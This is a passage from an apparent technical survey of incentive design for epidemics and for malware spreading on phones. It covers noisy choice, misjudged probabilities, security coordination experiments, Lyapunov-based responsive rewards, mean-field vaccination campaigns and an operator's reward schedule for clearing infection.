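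Imitation, where people copy whoever is doing better, does not have this benefit. Without infection, those who ignore the advice do better, so the others gradually copy them until nobody follows it. The infection-free state is therefore unstable whenever β/δ is above 1.

Imprecise choice can also stabilize the level of an infection that persists. In a second example, with β/δ = 2.5, the population settles with half the people following the advice and 20% infected if σ is below 14. Above that, choice is precise enough that small changes in infection cause large changes in behavior, and the system does not settle. Imitation in the same example leads to continuing waves, with an average of about 27% infected. The payoffs in this example are a special case because they make both options equally good exactly when half the people follow the advice.

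These results reverse the earlier finding that, among perfectly calculating users, caution could reduce a persistent infection but could not change the threshold. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues allow for an exception in their version with gradual responses, where the infection dies out if the share of users who go unprotected in its absence is below δ/β. However, they consider it reasonable to expect everyone to go unprotected when there is no infection. In the main example of Maitra and colleagues, at least 40% of people must keep taking precautions when the disease is absent.

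The benefit also depends on the options available. When users have two options and one is cautious, random choice always produces some caution. In the phone model, owners instead choose how many tasks to serve. At a reward of 4, a precise owner serves 4 tasks when there is no infection. If owners picked any level between 0 and 16 at random, they would serve 8 tasks on average, and the critical infection rate would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. If the contract allowed at most 4 tasks, random choice would give an average of 2 and a critical rate of 0.5, just enough to stop the infection in the running example. An operator that expects careless choices can therefore protect the network by capping the number of tasks each owner can serve.

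### Misjudging the odds

Psychologists and economists have found that people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for this, due to Prelec, turns a true probability p into a perceived one:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α).

With α = 1, people perceive probabilities correctly, and the lower α is, the more they distort them. With α = 0.5, a 1% risk feels like 12% and a 90% risk feels like 72%. People judge a probability of 1/e, or about 37%, correctly for any α.

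*Game-Theoretic Vaccination Against Networked SIS Epidemics and Impacts of Human Decision-Making* (Hota and Sundaram, 2017) applies this to people who can buy a fully effective vaccine. Those who do not buy it risk infection, and more contacts mean a greater risk. At equilibrium, people on the borderline between buying and not buying perceive a risk about equal to the vaccine's price divided by the loss from infection. If the vaccine is expensive, these people face a large risk and underestimate it, so fewer people buy the vaccine than if everyone judged the risk accurately. If it is cheap, they overestimate a small risk, so more people buy it. With Prelec's formula, the effect switches direction when the price is about 37% of the loss.

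The next table shows this calculation for a population in which everyone has the same number of contacts, the basic reproduction number is 4, and α = 0.5.

| Price as a share of the loss | Vaccinated, accurate judgment | Vaccinated, distorted judgment | Infected, accurate judgment | Infected, distorted judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 75% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 69% | 73% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% | 25% | 41% |
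| 70% | 17% | 0% | 58% | 75% |

A subsidy that cuts the vaccine's price from 50% to 20% of the loss leads about twice as many additional people to buy it when they misjudge risk as when they judge it accurately. A small subsidy at a high price may have no effect, because nobody in the example buys the vaccine until its price falls below 58% of the loss. Hota and Sundaram recommend lowering the price below the level at which people start to overestimate the risk.

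The same distortion could help the phone network, because owners' exaggerated fear of infection would largely make up for their lack of concern for other people. At the equilibrium in the running example, each task has a 6.4% chance of infecting the phone, which would feel like 19% to an owner with α = 0.5. If owners judged every task this way, they would cut back until only about 0.5% of phones were compromised, compared with 12.8% for owners who judge the risk accurately. Their average utility would be 1.82 instead of 1.51, close to the best possible 1.83.

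But owners might think about a longer period instead of a single task. An owner at that equilibrium has a 77% chance of at least one infection during ten units of time in service, which would feel like only 60%, so the same bias would make owners less careful. An operator that wanted more caution would do better to state the risk per task than per month.

### When misjudgment creates a second equilibrium

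Distorted probabilities can also change how users respond to each other. *Interdependent Security Games on Networks under Behavioral Probability Weighting* (Hota and Sundaram, 2015) studies users who choose how much protection to buy, from none to full. In one version, the chance of a successful attack on a user is 1 minus the average protection of that user and their neighbors.

Suppose five users are all neighbors of one another and a successful attack costs each of them 100. Each user who buys full protection lowers the chance of a successful attack by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20 to that user. Someone who judges probabilities accurately therefore buys full protection if it costs less than 20 and none if it costs more, whatever the other users choose.

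With α = 0.5, the value of a 20-point reduction depends on where it starts. Going from 20% to zero feels like a reduction of 28 points, but going from 40% to 20% feels like only 10. The outcomes below are calculated from their model.

| Cost of full protection | Attack probability, accurate judgment | Attack probability, distorted judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0% or 79% |
| 25 | 100% | 0% or 90% |

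When protection costs 16, users who judge accurately have only one equilibrium, which is completely safe. Distorted judgment adds a second equilibrium, in which each user might buy about a fifth of full protection. An organizer could move users out of it with a temporary payment, as with the airlines, but would have to get four of the five users fully protected before the fifth would do the same without payment.

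When protection costs 25, users who judge risk accurately buy none. If users misjudge risk, full protection can be an equilibrium, because anyone who gave up protection would perceive their risk as jumping from zero to 28%. Hota and Sundaram suggest that designers could look for incentives that lead users to this kind of equilibrium. A subsidy that ended too early would leave users at the equilibrium with less protection.

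### What people do in experiments

Both kinds of tipping assume that people respond to what they expect others to do. Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, tested in the laboratory how well people coordinate security investments. So did Shafran, in *Interdependent security experiments*, with a choice much like that of the two airlines. Subjects decided whether to pay to reduce their risk of a loss, and the size of the risk depended on what the others did. In the better of the two equilibria, everyone pays.

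Subjects rarely reached the better equilibrium. They did slightly better in similar coordination games that did not involve paying to reduce a risk. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from coordination itself, with uncertain losses adding a little. An organizer should probably expect to pay some users first, rather than rely on an announcement alone to move everyone to the better equilibrium.

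The subjects may still have been thinking strategically, since keeping your own money is the best response if you expect others not to pay. But the result is evidence against the assumption that strategic users will find the best equilibrium on their own, which some of the more favorable predictions about voluntary mechanisms require.

A threat can also make people less selfish than the models assume. *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation* reports an experiment in which 105 people in groups of three chose how much to contribute to a public good. They free-rode less when they faced a threat of electric shocks. This is only indirect evidence about security, since the participants were not choosing protection against a risk they could pass on, and an electric shock is much harder to ignore than a phone that may be compromised.

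Higher pay led more people to run an unknown program in an experiment by Christin and colleagues, but a hundredfold increase only about doubled the share who did.

These findings support the assumption that users react to incentives, but give much less support to the assumption that they calculate an equilibrium. The operator's best reward in the phone model does not depend on the second assumption. If participation does not rise as the infection spreads, the operator can rely on the average participation it observes in a healthy network, even if some owners choose carelessly. If the operator instead calculated this average from the owners' costs and assumed perfect choice, it would expect 4 tasks at a reward of 4, and would be badly wrong about owners who pick at random between 0 and 16.

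## Rewards that change with the infection

The constant reward that is best for the phone operator in the long run does not cap how many phones are compromised along the way. When behavior and infection both take time to adjust, infection can rise far above the level where it finally settles, so a designer has a reason to vary payments over time.

### What a constant reward misses

*Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* (Park, Certorio and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards for caution during an epidemic. Infected people recover at rate δ with temporary immunity, which they lose at rate ω. Each person follows one of several strategies. Strategy i has a transmission rate βᵢ, and safer strategies place a greater burden on the person. If a share xᵢ of people follow strategy i, the average transmission rate is B = Σ xᵢβᵢ.

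When infection is steady, the susceptible share is δ/B, as in the model of Theodorakopoulos and colleagues. Everyone else is either infected (I) or immune (R). As many people must become immune as lose their immunity, so δI = ωR. The infected share is therefore

I = η(1 − δ/B), where η = ω/(ω + δ).

In the main example, infection lasts 10 days on average and immunity 200. The safer of the two strategies has a transmission rate of 0.15 per day, compared with 0.19 for the riskier one, and costs about 0.2 more. People reconsider their strategy about once a day and follow the logit choice rule, with enough noise that many pick the worse option.

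Suppose everyone starts out cautious and infection is at 1.6%, where it would stay if they all remained cautious. Without a reward, fewer than half the population are still cautious after a few days. Too few people are immune by then to offset the drop in caution, so infection grows for almost three months. The outcomes below are calculated from the paper's equations.

| Policy | Peak infection | Long-run infection |
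|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays cautious | 1.6% | 1.59% |
| No reward | 3.2% | 1.99% |
| Constant reward | 3.0% | 1.95% |
| Reward that responds to the epidemic (κ = 10) | 2.7% | 1.95% |

The constant reward pays 0.287 to each cautious person, which uses the whole budget of 0.15 per member of the population. It raises the cautious share only from 45% to 52%, so about 86% of the money goes to people who would have been cautious anyway. A budget of 1 would reduce long-run infection to 1.78%.

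Perfect compliance alone would not remove the overshoot. Martins, Certório and La (2023), in *Epidemic population games and evolutionary dynamics*, point out that infection also tends to overshoot in models where a planner controls the transmission rate directly, unless the policy prevents it. But that planner can foresee the overshoot. A planner who wrongly expects compliance also misjudges the transmission rate, and may keep misjudging it as people respond to each rise and fall in infection.

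### A rule that follows the epidemic

The designer in Park and colleagues' model first finds the lowest average transmission rate β* that the budget can sustain, and the rewards r* that achieve it. The target infection level follows from the formula above. While the epidemic is away from this target, the reward for strategy i is approximately

rᵢ = rᵢ* + qβᵢ.

The adjustment q is the same for everyone. When it is negative, it lowers the rewards for risky strategies more than those for safe ones, so caution becomes relatively more rewarding. A designer who does not want to charge anyone can add the same amount to every reward until none is negative. This costs the designer more but does not change people's choices.

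Let Î and R̂ be the infected and immune shares that current behavior would sustain in the long run. The designer changes q at the rate

dq/dt = κ[(Î − I) + η ln(I/Î) + υ²(β* − B) + (B/δ)(R − R̂)(1 − η − R)].

The constant κ sets how quickly rewards respond, and υ sets how much weight the designer gives to transmission being off target. Three conditions push q down, which favors caution: transmission is above the target, fewer people are immune than current behavior would sustain, and, in the range that matters here, fewer people are infected than current behavior would sustain.

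The last condition raises the reward for caution when infection is low, because infection below Î has room to grow and the rule responds before it does. A designer who waited for a high infection count would reward caution only after much of the damage was done.

In Park and colleagues' simulations, a higher κ reduced the overshoot but temporarily raised spending. In the table above, with κ = 10 and υ = 3 as in the paper's example, the peak falls only from 3.0% to 2.7%, while the average payment temporarily reaches about three times the long-run budget. The model's budget limits spending only once the epidemic has settled, so a government with a fixed sum for the first year would need a further constraint.

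### A quantity that can only fall

To prove that their rule works, Park and colleagues use a *Lyapunov function*, a number calculated from the current state of the whole system that never increases over time. For a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, the total energy is such a number. It keeps falling, so the ball must come to rest at the bottom and can never climb higher than its starting energy allows.

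For the epidemic, the function is

L = B(I − Î) + BÎ ln(Î/I) + B²(R − R̂)²/(2δ) + υ²(B − β*)²/2 + S/κ.

The first two terms together measure how far infection is from the level that current behavior would sustain. The third term does the same for immunity, and the fourth measures how far transmission is from its target. S measures how far people's choices are from those that current rewards would eventually produce. Each part is zero at the target and never negative.

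Changes in behavior could raise some parts of L, but the reward rule cancels these increases. The remaining terms make L fall whenever infection or immunity is away from its sustainable level or people are still adjusting. Because L cannot fall below zero, infection and immunity must settle at their sustainable levels and people must stop adjusting. The formula for q then reduces to κυ²(β* − B), so rewards keep changing until transmission reaches β*. The system therefore reaches the target from any starting point with some infection, provided that the average transmission rate stays above the recovery rate.

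The same function, L, limits peak infection. A very high infection level would require a larger L than the system started with, so the epidemic cannot reach it. This limit holds at every moment, and the designer can calculate it in advance. The same method gives a maximum for the average payment.

Such guarantees can be loose. In the example, L starts at about 0.0016 + 0.65/κ, mostly because universal caution is far from what the rewards encourage. With κ = 10, the formula guarantees only that infections stay below about 50%, though the actual peak is 2.7%. With κ = 100, the guaranteed limit is about 10%, and however fast the response, it is never lower than 4.6%. The limit is much tighter if the designer starts from a settled epidemic and changes the rewards in small steps.

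### What the designer has to know

The original rule of Martins and colleagues does not require the designer to know exactly how people revise their choices, as long as people generally move towards better-paid strategies and stop when no other strategy pays more. It assumes people see payoffs accurately. Park and colleagues allow for misperception, but to stay within the budget, their designer needs to know how noisy people's choices are.

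A mistake about the noise does not affect the infection target, because q keeps adjusting until transmission reaches the chosen rate, but it does affect the cost. To avoid this mistake, the designer can survey people about which strategy they would choose at stated rewards. In one simulation, the designer polled 1,000 people every 30 days and after 240 days had the 8,000 answers needed for the required accuracy at 95% confidence.

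The designer then moved to the rewards that were best for the estimated noise. Changing the rewards all at once caused a second overshoot. Changing them gradually, using L to guide how large each step could be, reduced the overshoot but temporarily required penalties. Real survey answers may be less reliable than simulated ones because people can say they would be cautious and then behave differently.

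Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, address the same problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. They use it to design added rewards without knowing beforehand how the population learns.

*Incentive Designs for Learning Agents to Stabilize Coupled Exogenous Systems* (Certório, Martins and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method beyond epidemics. It shows that the method can work for any system that has a single resting point and a suitable Lyapunov function of its own whenever behavior is held fixed. One example is farmers whose choices affect livestock and parasites. The paper also establishes a limit on the reward at any moment, which the original results did not guarantee.

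A reward can reduce swings in behavior without requiring permanent payments. *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (Jeng and Martins, 2026) studies drivers who choose among three routes. Drivers pay a toll on a route when its congestion is growing and receive a bonus when it is shrinking. Once traffic settles, the toll is zero and the equilibrium is the same as without it. A single Lyapunov function covers a wide range of learning rules, including some that are very close to imitation. The proof does not cover noisy choice rules such as logit, and the example has no infection that keeps spreading while drivers adjust.

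### A campaign planned in advance

A government that has to commit to its policy on the first day cannot use a responsive rule. Liu and Dayanıklı model this case as a Stackelberg game with a very large population whose members play a *mean-field game*. Each person responds to the average behavior of everyone else instead of to particular individuals. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, describe such games as a way to find approximate equilibria that would otherwise be hard to calculate.

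The government in Liu and Dayanıklı's model announces a path of social distancing guidelines and vaccination rates. A guideline g is a recommended level of socializing between 0 and 1, and it can differ for susceptible, infected and immune people. Anyone who chooses a level a instead bears a cost of (g − a)². Infection has a separate cost. In equilibrium, susceptible people choose

a = g − βZ(U_I − U_S)/2,

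where β is the transmission rate, Z is the infected share multiplied by how much infected people socialize, and U_I and U_S are the expected future costs of someone who is infected or susceptible. People therefore socialize less than the guideline recommends when infection is common and costly.

Nobody in this equilibrium socializes more than the guideline allows. Infected people follow their own guideline exactly, because they are already ill and departing from it would only make them worse off. The model captures voluntary caution well, but it leaves out people who ignore the rules because they enjoy normal life more. It also leaves out vaccine refusal, since the government sets the vaccination rate directly.

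Strict guidelines and vaccination both use up the budget. The government may overspend, but its penalty grows with the square of the final deficit. Liu and Dayanıklı simulated 70 days, with 5% of people infected at the start, infections lasting about 12 days on average, and permanent immunity. They compared the best policy with two fixed ones, in which the government either did almost nothing or followed its health authority's recommendations throughout.

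Infection was visibly lower under the best policy than under either alternative. The government spent more on vaccination and generally less on distancing than it did when following the recommendations. It also spent much more of its money early and ended with a substantially smaller deficit. The recommended policy initially costs about 0.03 per day, a rate that would use up the total budget of 1 in about a month.

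This result partly reflects the assumption that immunity never wears off. Vaccination protects someone for the rest of the campaign, so it achieves very little on the last day. Liu and Dayanıklı acknowledge that the numbers also depend strongly on the chosen costs. If the starting budget is very small or vaccination is expensive, the calculated policy could fall outside the allowed range.

The two approaches make very different demands on designers and users:

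| | Park and colleagues | Liu and Dayanıklı |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer observes | Current infection, immunity and choices | Only the starting situation |
| What users know | Current rewards and costs, with errors | The announced policy and the future course of the epidemic |
| How users respond | Gradually, and sometimes by choosing the worse option | Immediately, with the best plan for themselves |
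| Budget | Limit on long-run spending | Total for the campaign, with a penalty for overspending |
| What the proofs guarantee | Infection reaches the target, with a limit on the peak | The equations for the best policy have one solution over a short enough period |

If the government's model is right, fixing a plan in advance has no disadvantage, because events unfold as predicted. But if the disease spreads more easily than expected, the plan does not adjust. The responsive rule uses new observations, but it is designed only to reach a long-run target, not to minimize the cost of getting there.

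### Information instead of payment

A designer might also change behavior by helping people understand the risk. In *Understanding Nash epidemics* (2025), Schnyder, Molina and colleagues derive a simple relationship between the current number of infections and how much distancing is rational. They suggest authorities could teach people this relationship as a rule of thumb, which would "bootstrap" rational behavior without everyone having to solve the model.

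The phone operator could publish a similar rule. At a reward of 4 in the running example, the best participation level a satisfies

θ = (2 − √a)/(a + √a).

If all owners used this rule with accurate reports of the compromised fraction, the infection would settle at the equilibrium level of 12.8%.

But such advice does not remove the externality, so the infection persists even if everyone follows it perfectly. Prompt information can also backfire, as more frequent updates did in Theodorakopoulos and colleagues' model. Information works best for correcting mistakes, while payment can also change what is worth doing once people understand the risk.

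### From diseases to computers

In Park and colleagues' example, infection overshoots because immunity builds up slowly. The phone infection gives no immunity, so it does not overshoot if participation levels are fixed or owners adjust them immediately.

The overshoot can return if owners adjust slowly. Suppose the owners in the running example start at 4 tasks, with 1% of phones compromised, and close the gap to their best level at a rate of 10% per recovery time. Solving the equations gives a compromised fraction that peaks at about 34% after seven recovery times and eventually settles at 12.8%. A responsive reward could therefore be useful for phones too, if owners rarely revise their contracts.

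The operator would need to know the compromised fraction to use such a rule. It could estimate this from the gap between promised and completed work, as long as healthy phones deliver everything they promise. If owners promise 2.29 tasks each and complete 2 on average, about 13% of phones are out of service.

The guarantee of reaching a target is harder to apply to the phone operator's problem. Park and colleagues assume that pushing transmission down to the recovery rate is too expensive, so their designer always manages a persistent infection. The phone operator, however, does best exactly at the threshold where the infection dies out. There, the sustainable infection level is zero and the logarithm in the reward rule is undefined. The operator could use a similar rule to hold infection at a low positive level, but not to eliminate it.

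Liu and Dayanıklı's case for early vaccination would apply to a software patch that blocks an attack permanently. It would be weaker if attackers soon found a way around the patch, and it does not apply to a repair that leaves the phone as vulnerable as before.

For phones without immunity, the infection equation limits how much a changing reward can achieve. Dividing it by θ shows that the infection shrinks at a proportional rate of β times the gap between 1/τ and effective participation. To reduce the compromised fraction from θ₀ to θ₁, the network must therefore give up a total of

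ln(θ₀/θ₁)/β

tasks per phone, compared with working at the cap of 1/τ throughout. The total is the same whether the reduction is fast or slow.

Suppose the operator has been paying 4 and wants to reduce the compromised fraction from 12.8% to 1% before switching to its best constant reward of 2. To do this, the network must give up about 5.1 tasks per phone. The next table compares three temporary rewards, assuming owners adapt immediately. Lost income is the shortfall from the 12 per unit of time that the operator would earn with no infection.

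| Reward until 1% of phones are compromised | Recovery times needed | Operator's lost income per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 26 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 31 |

Stopping the service clears the infection eight times as fast as offering a reward of 2 and costs the operator the same. A reward of 1.5 is cheaper than either, because the operator also pays less for each task completed in the meantime. If compromised phones also cost the operator money, the faster options become more attractive.
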